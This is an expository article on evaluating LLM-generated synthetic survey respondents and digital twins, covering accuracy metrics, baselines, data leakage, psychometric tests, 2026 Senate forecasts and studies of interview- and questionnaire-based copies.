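The ratio of standard deviations means little by itself, as Copy C's perfect 1 shows. A ratio below 1 isn't always a fault. If a model gives its best estimate of each person's answer, and those estimates correlate 0.5 with the real answers, their standard deviation will be half the real one. Ku and colleagues found a ratio of 0.72 for an ordinary statistical model, in the same range as their language models. They call this a variance ratio, but they divide standard deviations. Huang and Lee divide variances, which are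 the squares of standard deviations, so their 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini corresponds to a standard deviation ratio of about 0.51.

Huang and Lee's main measure, quadratic-weighted kappa, combines several of these properties. It divides the mean squared error by $s_c^2 + s_h^2 + (\bar c - \bar h)^2$, the squared error expected if the copy's answers were unrelated to the people's, and subtracts the result from 1. Copy A scores 0 and Copy B 0.69, which fits most people's judgement of the two. But the divisor grows with the spread of the copy's answers, so kappa can rise without the errors getting smaller. In 8 of the 23 comparisons where a prompt change raised kappa, the squared error also rose.

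### Two kinds of correlation

Researchers report two kinds of correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers, and papers don't always make clear which one they use. An item-level correlation is calculated across people for a single question, as in the ten-person example. A profile correlation uses one person's answers to many questions. Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both for opinion and personality questionnaires in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, and the profile correlations were consistently higher.

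The reason is that questions differ in their averages. Suppose five questions have item means of 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, and a woman answers 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A copy that gives everybody the item mean has a profile correlation of 0.93 with her answers. Across people, its item-level correlation is zero on all five questions. More generally, let $V_m$ be the variance of the item means and $V_d$ the variance of the person's departures from them. If the departures are unrelated to the means, a copy that gives only item means has a profile correlation of

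$$\sqrt{\frac{V_m}{V_m+V_d}}$$

Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone gives a correlation of 0.71, without any information about the person, when the variance between question averages equals the variance among people's answers to the same question. Mixing questions with different scales, such as 1 to 4 and 0 to 10, can raise the correlation further.

Correlations across people therefore can't be compared with correlations across questions. Peng and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.20 across people, and pointed out that the much higher correlation in a well-known study of interview-based copies was calculated across questions. That study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), has since replaced its original GPT-4o results with ones from Claude Opus 5.5. On personality, the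 scores of copies given only a demographic profile correlated 0.73 with the participants' five trait scores. Yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the sample's average for every participant.

A researcher who wants to find out which people would vote for a candidate needs the correlation across people. The correlation across questions is relevant for reproducing which things one person likes more than others, but it has to be higher than the correlation obtained by using the average answer to each question as the prediction.

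### People's own consistency as a ceiling

People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, for reasons such as careless clicking or a real change of mind, and a copy can hardly be expected to match answers that people don't repeat. Researchers therefore ask the same people the same questions again and measure how closely the two sets of answers agree, which is called test-retest reliability. In Park and colleagues' study, the 1,052 participants gave the same answer to questions from the General Social Survey 79.5% of the time after two weeks.

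A copy's normalised accuracy is its score divided by the retest score. Peng and colleagues trace two widely quoted figures to this calculation: 85% for the original interview-based copies and 88% for the first Twin-2K-500 twins. The twins' accuracy before the division was 72%.

The division makes weak copies look good, because it fixes the top of the scale but leaves the bottom at zero, where no real copy would score. In Park and colleagues' data, giving every participant the sample's most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 59.3/79.5, or 75%. Random guessing gets 44%. A fairer calculation subtracts the score of the most common answer first:

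$$\frac{\text{copy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{retest} - \text{baseline}}$$

The best prompted copies in the study were right 72.8% of the time. That is 92% of the retest score, but it covers only 67% of the distance between the score for always guessing the most common answer and the retest score. Copies with a demographic profile were right 60.4% of the time, which is 76% of the retest score but covers only 5% of that distance.

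A copy can also match a person's answers more often than she matches her own on a retest, so the retest isn't a strict upper limit. If someone says yes to a question four times out of five, at random, her answers on two occasions agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a copy that always says yes agrees with her 80% of the time. A longer wait before the retest would usually lower people's agreement with themselves, which would raise every normalised score without any change to the copies. For 108 of 131 questions, Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent over two weeks than members of the General Social Survey's own panels were estimated to be over two years.

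Researchers usually adjust correlations with Spearman's correction, which divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_c \rho_h}$, where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_h$ are the reliabilities of the copy's and the people's answers. The result estimates how well the two sets of answers would correlate if neither contained random variation. On questions with ordered options, the correction raised the correlation for Park and colleagues' best prompted copies from 0.64 to 0.74. The higher figure applies to the stable opinions behind the answers, which nobody observes directly, so 0.64 is the relevant figure for predicting the answer a person will actually give.

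### What to compare a copy with

A score is only meaningful when compared with what simpler methods achieve. The table gives four baselines from three studies. The Twin-2K-500 figures use accuracy with partial credit, and the others use exact agreement.

| Baseline | General Social Survey | New studies on Twin-2K-500 | Taiwanese election survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 0.629 | about 25% |
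| No information about the person | 59.3% | 0.734 | 46.6% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.746 | 47.0% |
| Statistical model with other survey answers | 72.6% | not tested | 58.3% |

Peng and colleagues' standard twins scored 0.748, only 0.014 more than the same model with an empty profile. The best prompted copy scored 72.8% in Park and colleagues' study of the General Social Survey and 52.1% in Ku and colleagues' Taiwanese study, so the twins would look like the best of the three if the baselines were left out.

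The second row can come from a model with an empty profile, as it did for Twin-2K-500, or from giving everyone the same answer. The shared answer that is hardest to beat depends on the measure. The most common answer maximises exact agreement, the median maximises accuracy, and the item mean minimises squared error. In the ten-person example all three are 3, but on a lopsided question they differ. Calculating any of them requires real answers to the question, which a prompted copy may not have had. Park and colleagues checked how much this matters by taking the most common answers from the public 2022 General Social Survey instead of their own sample. On the 132 questions they could compare, those answers were right 56.3% of the time.

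Results for copies built only on demographics are worth reporting in a separate row because demographics are easy to collect. If a copy built on a two-hour interview does no better than one built on age, education and party, the interview didn't improve the match, at least for the questions in the test.

The statistical model is the hardest baseline to beat, and people disagree about how fair it is. Park and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, and Ku and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both were trained on other people's answers to the same question they had to predict, with about 960 people per run in the Taiwanese case. Ku and colleagues' language models also had some information about other people's answers, since the prompt included the population's distribution of answers to each question. Nobody has individual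 answers to train on for a new question, so a prompted model may be the only option. Where those answers do exist, it is hard to justify using a language model that predicts less accurately than a random forest.

Huang and Lee's comparison was more even, because the language models and the regression had the same six traits for each person. They fitted an ordered logit, a standard regression for ranked options, and tested it on respondents it had not learned from. Its kappa was clearly higher in four of six comparisons with language models and statistically indistinguishable in the other two.

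### Leakage

All these comparisons assume that the copy had no access to the answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term leakage for any feature of a test that lets a model use information it should not have.

Leakage can come from the profile. If it contains a person's rating of the president's honesty, a held-out question about trust in the president tests very little. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question, first with a language model and then by hand, and removed 27 survey questions that were too close to something in the interview. When predicting a personality trait, they withheld all of the person's answers on that trait. Even so, the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining survey questions, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

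How much the test questions can overlap with the profile depends on what the copy is for. Ku and colleagues chose held-out questions that each had at least one related question in the profile. For example, the model predicted a person's trust in the executive branch from a profile that included their answers to two other questions on institutional trust. A score from this design is a reasonable guide for an organisation adding a question on a topic the profile already covers, but it is probably too optimistic for a new topic.

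The other source is the model's training data. Large surveys publish their questions and results, and models train on much of what is public. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), which covers 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires, reports that models can recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. For policy surveys, training on published results probably improves scores on group measures most, because a published table shows the share of people who gave each answer but not who they were. A model that has memorised the table could reproduce the average answer to each question and still be unable to tell two respondents apart.

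Researchers can look for this kind of leakage by comparing famous material with new material. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. Their digital twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment and none in a newly designed one. The researchers think the twins were probably following the published literature. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports polling errors of about two points on presidential approval and voting intentions for Congress, and up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. That pattern fits leakage, but it would also appear if models had more text to learn from on prominent subjects.

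A safer test uses a survey conducted after the model's training data ended. For this reason, *Survey Response Generation* adds a survey on the 2025 German election to two older ones from 2016 and 2017. This protection is temporary, because models released later may have the 2025 results in their training data too.

### Do the answers fit together as people's do?

Every measure described so far, except profile correlation, compares answers to one question at a time. A copy could do well on each question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. The average strength of the correlation between two survey questions was 0.12 among Park and colleagues' participants, but 0.36 among their copies given a demographic profile. Someone studying those copies would conclude that Americans' opinions are much more strongly correlated than they are.

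Psychometrics, the study of how well questionnaires measure what they are supposed to, has stricter tests for this. Zhang and Ma applied them to digital twins in 2026, using a personality questionnaire of 44 statements that ought to fall into five groups, one for each major trait. They first tested for configural invariance, which means that the statements form the same groups in the twins' answers as in people's. They then tested for metric invariance, which means that each statement is also tied to its group as strongly in the twins' answers as in people's. They left out even stricter tests of whether averages and spreads are equal, because answers that vary too little would probably fail those whatever the reason.

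Google's Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five groups with all seven kinds of profile, from demographics alone to the full record, while Qwen 3.5 Plus reproduced them with only one. No model passed the test for metric invariance with any profile. More than half of the statements differed between humans and twins in how strongly they were tied to their group, and in many cases the tie was stronger among the twins. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half differed, but the human answers to it didn't form five clean groups.

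Zhang and Ma also tested what they call nomothetic span, or whether trait scores relate to other psychological measures in the same way for twins as for people. The match improved when the profile contained information relevant to personality, and using only the relevant information worked about as well as using the full record. Twins can therefore be useful for roughly estimating which traits go together. But a twin and a person with the same openness score may have given different patterns of answers, and a regression on the twins' scores may partly reflect how the model links the statements.

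These tests need a questionnaire whose structure researchers already agree on. Policy questions, such as those about fuel taxes, immigration and rural buses, rarely have an agreed structure, so researchers have to start the comparison from whatever pattern the real answers show.

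## How closely do models reproduce the opinions of groups and whole populations?

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues, whose work started research on synthetic samples, also proposed a standard for judging them, called algorithmic fidelity. A model meets it if the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in its answers mirror those within real groups of people. The standard has four conditions: readers can't tell the model's text from people's, they can infer the profile the model was given from its text, the text follows naturally from that profile, and the answers are related to each other as people's are.

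### The first results

Their best-known test was whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could predict how people had voted. For each respondent to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory covering traits such as race, age, sex, state, party and ideology. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about whom this person had voted for. The completions matched the real votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*.

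The totals were less impressive. These are the Republican candidate's shares of the two-party vote:

| | Survey respondents | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

The largest error came in 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training data ended. The high rate of individual matches is due in large part to the backstories, which included party and ideology, and these nearly determine how most Americans vote. GPT-3 did much worse among independents who leaned towards neither party.

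*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with the answers of 60 American groups. When the models weren't told which group to answer for, their views were about as far from the groups' as Democrats' views on climate change are from Republicans'. One OpenAI model gave a probability of more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models matched worst. Telling a model which group to answer for usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the match was still worse for the groups it had matched badly before.

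The pattern was similar across countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model from Anthropic on 2,556 questions from two international surveys. By default, its answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model gave answers closer to that country's real ones, though sometimes by relying on a stereotype. Translating the question into a country's language didn't reliably help.

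In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues returned to the American election study with a newer model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They gave it personas with demographic and political traits and asked how warmly each felt towards social and political groups. The averages were close to the real ones, but the answers varied far less from person to person. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, so a researcher who repeated the survey later could have mistaken a change in the model for a change in public opinion.

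### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Models have improved a great deal since then. The longest series of public tests on newer models comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and would lose business if synthetic samples worked. However, it does report results that favour synthetic samples.

In its first test, in 2025, Verasight compared the answers of 1,500 people with 1,500 model-generated ones. Two of the questions were whether people approved of Donald Trump and which party they would support for Congress. The synthetic shares for those two questions differed from the human ones by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump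 was as large as 15 points.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that neither GPT-5 nor more detailed profiles of respondents reliably improved accuracy. Morris and colleagues then tried to build the strongest synthetic sample they could, which came within about two points on presidential approval but missed by up to 12.8 on questions that pollsters ask less often. Within party groups, errors ran from 10.4 to 13.8 points. They concluded that digital twins can recover overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but fail on almost everything else, and that the twins' answers are predictions and shouldn't be called measurements of public opinion.

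A model can get close to a president's overall approval rating without knowing much about opinion. Suppose that 45% of adults lean Republican, 45% lean Democratic and 10% lean neither way, and that a Republican president has the approval of 88% of Republican leaners, 6% of Democratic leaners and 30% of the rest. His overall approval is 45.3%. A crude rule, on which every Republican leaner approves, every Democratic leaner disapproves and the rest split evenly, gives 50%. That is less than five points off, about as accurate as the best model in Verasight's first test. The rule doesn't help with questions that don't divide people by party.

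### The Senate elections of 2026

Much-polled questions such as presidential approval are also prone to leakage. Forecasting a future election avoids this problem. For its sixth report, published on 18 November 2026, Verasight fixed its forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before election day.

The researchers started with a table of 21 million cells, each representing a combination of traits and an estimate of how many people have it. They adjusted the table to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 personas per state from it and asked GPT-6-sol, a current OpenAI model, for the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Finally, they compared the state totals with preliminary election returns and with polling averages from the day they finalized the forecasts.

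| | Synthetic sample | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. Its square equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the misses around that lean. The third row is the square root of that variance, which for the synthetic sample is $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2}$, or 6.0. About two thirds of the difference between the two squared errors came from the synthetic sample's stronger lean towards Republicans, and the rest came from its less accurate estimates of the differences between states.

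These errors are in the margin between two candidates, so they look larger than they are when compared with the approval figures. If a candidate wins 52 to 48 and the forecast was 50 to 50, the forecast missed the margin by four points but the candidate's share by only two. An 8.3-point error in the margin is therefore an error of about 4 points in a candidate's share.

With only 14 races, a difference of one correctly called winner means little. The synthetic sample also had help from real people's data, namely the 2024 results and the figures on party identification. But it was compared with polling averages, which are usually more accurate than the single poll that a synthetic sample might replace. The result suggests only that polls were somewhat better on a type of question that ought to suit synthetic samples well.

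The largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 also had trouble with independents six years earlier. Party and past votes are weak predictors of what all these people will do next. This may also help explain the Republican lean. A model that mostly predicts people will vote as they did in 2024 will miss a shift away from the winning party, and the voters most likely to shift have the least informative profiles.

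The researchers also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that hadn't published its results at the time, so a comparison with the real answers is still to come.

### Differences between groups

Most people who use surveys want to know how groups differ, such as young and old people or Black and white adults, as well as the results for the whole population. The evidence against synthetic samples is stronger for these group differences than for the overall results.

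Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs some of the most respected American polls, published an experiment on 30 September 2026 that compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

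Those last two errors can occur together without changing the overall result. For example, if 75% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans say yes to a question, and the groups are the same size, 55% say yes overall. A synthetic sample in which 97% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans say yes gives the same 55%, but the gap between the parties grows from 40 points to 84. Disagreement within each party also shrinks. Two Democrats picked at random would give different answers 37.5% of the time in the real survey, but only about 6% of the time in the synthetic one. Someone reading the synthetic results would get the overall level of support right but wrongly conclude that Democrats are almost unanimous.

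Pew Research Center also has a stake in this question, because its work depends on interviewing people. In the Center's May 2026 *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, says that it uses AI estimates only for experiments and never for reporting. She says that research, including Pew's own, shows that such estimates stereotype groups, fit Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree. She allows that AI may imitate people's answers more accurately in time.

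Researchers without a polling business have reached similar conclusions. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave demographic personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. For groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, the survey's overall average was a more accurate estimate of a group's answer than the models' answers were.

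That baseline can be hard to beat because groups often differ by less than a model's typical error. Suppose 62% of graduates and 56% of everyone else support a policy, and a third of respondents are graduates, so the average is 58%. Using the average for both groups is wrong by 4 points for graduates and 2 for the others. A model that estimates 70% for graduates and 50% for the others gets the direction of the difference right, and its overall average is only about a point off, but it is wrong by 8 points for graduates and 6 for the others. A model has to estimate the size of a difference as well as its direction to be worth using for groups.

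Ratto's models reproduced neither reliably. They rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Across all questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This matters for the uses Ratto has in mind, such as designing policy and counselling people about health or jobs, because policies on health and jobs often concern these people.

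Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models were considerably less accurate for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, although some proponents had hoped models would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. They also found that changing the order of the details in a profile could move the overall result by ten points or more.

The studies disagree about whether models make groups too different or too similar. Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups. In the Senate test, the differences between groups of synthetic voters were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79 against estimates from the CNN Voter Poll, but they were too small. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. Which error appears may depend on the question and on how researchers build the sample and read off its answers. Since both errors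 occur, multiplying every gap in a synthetic survey by the same factor wouldn't correct them.

### What the sellers report

Companies that sell synthetic respondents publish better figures. StatSocial builds twins from data about the behaviour of more than 100 million American adults, and its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* reports an average error of 3.3 points against benchmarks that include results from Pew, Gallup, Nielsen, the Census and the Federal Reserve. The company puts typical error at 1 to 3 points for panels recruited by random sampling and 5 to 6 points for online panels that anyone can join. On those figures, its twins would be nearly as accurate as the best surveys, and they answer in under two hours.

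An average like this depends heavily on the mix of questions. The errors over all the options can add up to at most 200 points, so on a question with $K$ options the average error can't exceed $200/K$. A copy that always spreads its answers evenly would be off by 20 points on a yes-or-no question that people answer 70% to 30%, but by only 6 on a ten-option question where one option has 40% and the other nine share the rest equally. Benchmarks with many long lists of options will therefore give even a weak method a low average error. Sources such as the Census and the Federal Reserve also publish a great deal about people's circumstances, and accuracy on those is weak evidence of accuracy on opinions. Many of their results are public, so they could have been in a model's training data.

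A study of a British product, Electric Twin's synthetic audience, made a more direct comparison. The synthetic audience and several online panels answered the same questions, with the same targets for age, gender, education and past vote. A separate polling firm, Stack Data Strategy, handled the human fieldwork. CMOtech UK, a trade publication, reports that the synthetic results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. But the human panels differed from each other by as much as 20 points on voting intention. If a party has 20% support in one panel and 40% in another, any synthetic result between those figures counts as within the range.

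The width of the range is still the sellers' best argument. Many buyers of market research would otherwise use online panels that anyone can join, and these have serious problems too. Pew's Courtney Kennedy says they can measure the opinion of all adults well but have produced false results for young adults and rare behaviour, partly because some people click through surveys for the reward. A synthetic sample could therefore be inaccurate and still be as good as the panel it replaces. But to show this, a seller has to compare it with an outside standard, such as an election result or a high-quality survey, because falling somewhere among several inaccurate panels doesn't show how accurate it is.

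There is also a difference in how the errors behave. 50+1, a site that averages polls, leaves synthetic ones out for this reason. A real poll has a finite number of respondents, which gives it a measurable uncertainty, and different pollsters make partly different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. If each of $n$ polls has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$ and they all share a bias $b$, the expected squared error of their average is

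$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding polls shrinks only the second term, and so does adding respondents to a synthetic sample. Using a hundred thousand personas instead of a thousand would cut the random error on a 50% share from 1.6 points to 0.16, but a model that leaned too far towards Republicans would still do so. A margin of error calculated from the number of personas would therefore make the result look far more certain than it is. Errors in synthetic samples from different companies may not cancel out either, if the companies rely on the same few models.

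### Which questions come out well

Synthetic samples are most accurate on overall totals for questions that pollsters ask constantly and that people answer largely along party lines. Presidential approval is the clearest case. Vote choice comes next, with an error of about 4 points on a candidate's share in the 2026 Senate races, which the model couldn't have read about.

Verasight tested how well models reproduce opinions on subjects beyond politics. It invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions, put them to 2,000 American adults and generated a matching synthetic sample. The topics included health care, education, society and everyday life as well as politics. Verasight reports that the synthetic sample failed to reproduce people's answers on political and non-political questions alike. One question was about how often people take a break from digital devices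 for their wellbeing, and neither a person's party nor a long record of published polls helps much in predicting the answer.

The form of the question also affects how closely models match people's answers. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* shows that when respondents could tick several options, the model systematically left out some that people chose. In the 2025 test, about 3% of people answered "don't know", and even the best model almost never did. Missing that 3% hardly affects the average error, but on an obscure policy the share of people without an opinion may be the most useful thing a survey can measure.

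Models are particularly weak on questions about people's own experience. Ratto found that the models erased real differences between groups on some questions about access to services and other parts of daily life, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on others. A model can often guess what a Republican thinks of a Republican president, but whether people on low incomes in a given place have trouble seeing a doctor depends on what has happened to them. An official who relied on a synthetic survey could wrongly conclude that they have no more trouble than anyone else.

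## How closely do models reproduce one particular person's answers?

The idea behind digital twins is that a model might be able to work out how a person would answer questions nobody has asked her, if a researcher first collects enough information about her. For example, a woman on a low income could explain in an interview whether she has trouble seeing a doctor, which a model can't learn from a demographic persona.

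### Copies built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which they have since revised under a new title. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, following a shortened script from a sociological study called the American Voices Project. The script begins with the person's life story and goes on to family, neighbourhood, work, the police and politics. The interviewer asked an average of 82 follow-up questions in addition to the 99 in the script.

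Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey and took a 44-item test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered for each participant using the whole transcript and notes it had written earlier in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. The researchers compared these copies with two simpler kinds, one based only on the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology, and the other on a paragraph the participant had written about themselves.

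The interview copies gave the participant's answer to 68.9% of the General Social Survey questions, or 85% as often as participants matched their own earlier answers. On the same measure, copies built from demographics scored 71% and copies built from self-written paragraphs scored 70%. The researchers also built copies of 100 participants from their answers to the surveys and games. These scored 76%, so the researchers concluded that interviews inform a model about a person more effectively than surveys do.

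The newest version changes some of these results. On the 150 survey questions left after screening for overlap with the interview, GPT-4o's interview copies gave the right answer about 65.6% of the time, or 82% as often as participants matched their own answers. With Claude Opus 5.5, those figures rose to 69.4% and 87%. The newer model improved the demographic copies about as much as the others, so it guessed better in general but did not make much better use of what people had said about themselves.

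Copies built from survey answers also now do about as well as copies built from interviews, which did better in the first comparison. Combining the two gives 72.8%. The gap may have closed because the first comparison withheld every answer in the same category as the question being predicted, while the newer one withholds only the General Social Survey questions being asked. A survey copy can therefore draw on the person's answers to closely related questions. The change of model probably isn't the reason, because GPT-4o's survey copies also come within a point of its interview copies in the newer results.

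Interviews and surveys help with different things. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a copy agrees with people no more often than it would by chance and 1 when it always agrees.

| | People's own retest | Interview and survey | Survey | Interview | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and vote | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
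| Descriptions of oneself | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Facts and behaviour | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

A transcript contains or implies the answer to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. People asked about their lives usually mention whether they work, but few mention what they think of highway spending. A person's other opinions are a better guide than a transcript to what they think about a given issue.

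Much of a long interview is also redundant. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model gained little from the way people expressed themselves.

The copies did worse on behaviour. In the economic games, guessing the average choice for everyone came at least as close to participants' choices as any of the prompted copies did. In the experiments, even the best-informed copies typically showed effects about five times as large as the participants'. The first version reported a correlation of 0.98 between the sizes of the copies' and the participants' effects. This fell to 0.68 for the same GPT-4o copies after the researchers corrected the effect sizes for one of the five experiments. They had originally listed the participants' effect in that experiment as 9.45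 instead of 0.41, and one extreme value among five can produce a nearly perfect correlation by itself.

Peng and colleagues object that the transcripts aren't public, so outsiders can't fully judge how much the interviews had already covered the test questions. The newer version partly addresses this by screening for overlap and offering researchers the participants' survey answers and the copies' answers. The transcripts remain private because they could identify people. Three of the study's researchers, including Park, have founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

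### Twins built from questionnaires

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset that researchers can use to build and test twins. Olivier Toubia and colleagues recruited Americans for four rounds of questions in early 2025, and 2,058 people completed all four. The first three rounds contained 500 questions, of which 279 came from personality tests, 85 from tests of cognitive ability and 34 from tests of economic preferences. The rest covered demographics, classic experiments on biased judgement, and whether people would buy products at given prices. The fourth round repeated the 88 questions from the experiments and the pricing study as a retest.

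The first twins built from this dataset were 72% accurate but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. The original test didn't compare the twins with a simpler method. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reconstructed the test and found that giving everyone the average answer to each question scored 75.6%, compared with 72.7% for the twins.

Peng and 22 co-authors, most of them at Columbia University, then ran a much harder test. Between April and June 2025 they invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including privacy, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and political news. In all, 1,784 people took part. The researchers registered in advance 164 outcomes to measure, such as how willing someone would be to share a particular article. GPT-4.1 received each person's complete earlier record, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same questions.

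| Profile | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The empty profile's correlation isn't zero because some studies showed different versions of a question to different people. People retested on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks scored about 0.82, but those were different questions, so that figure is only a rough guide to the best score possible here.

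The twins captured some information about individuals, since their answers correlated positively with those of the people they copied for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But the correlation was usually weak, and the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 outcomes. The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error to expect from asking ten randomly chosen people.

Changing the set-up made little difference. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, and Centaur, the model trained on choices from psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned off did best, with a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Correlations were lower on political outcomes and on questions where one answer looks more respectable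 than the others.

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of copies with an empty profile, but by 0.252 from those of the people themselves. The second is stereotyping, because the twins' answers were even closer to those of copies given only demographics, differing by 0.132. The third is representation bias, meaning that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

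The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, and more favourable views of technology, including algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising. The last distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to get everything right when people did not. They also failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding an option changes which of the existing options people choose.

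The distances are weaker evidence for the first two distortions than they seem. Suppose a copy gives its best estimate of each person's answer, and the estimates correlate $r$ with the real answers, whose variance is $\sigma^2$. The average squared distance is then $r^2\sigma^2$ from the estimates to the overall average, and $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$ from the estimates to the people's real answers. The first is smaller whenever $r$ is below 0.71, so even an unbiased copy would be closer to the average than to the people unless it predicted them far better than anyone has managed on these outcomes. The better evidence of stereotyping is that copies based on 500 answers were not clearly more accurate than copies based on 14 demographic traits.

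### Better ranking without better accuracy

The full record raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. But as the ten-person example showed, copies can rank people more accurately without giving answers closer to theirs.

It also matters how much the copies' answers vary. The mean squared error of a set of copies is

$$(\bar c-\bar h)^2 + s_h^2 + s_c^2 - 2\,r\,s_c\,s_h$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar h$ are the averages of the copied and real answers, $s_c$ and $s_h$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them. If every copy gives the same answer, $s_c$ is zero and only the first two terms remain. Letting the copies differ adds $s_c^2$ to the error and removes $2\,r\,s_c\,s_h$. This reduces the error only if $s_c$ is less than $2\,r\,s_h$.

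With the best set-up in the mega-study, $r$ was about 0.23, so the twins' answers could vary up to 0.46 times as much as people's before the variation increased the error overall. *Item-Mean Surrogates* puts the figure at 0.63 for the typical question. By the formula, the differences between the twins increased the error by roughly a tenth of the variance in people's answers. The twins varied less than a real population, but still too much given how little they could predict about each person. The published accuracy score uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, but the trade-off is similar.

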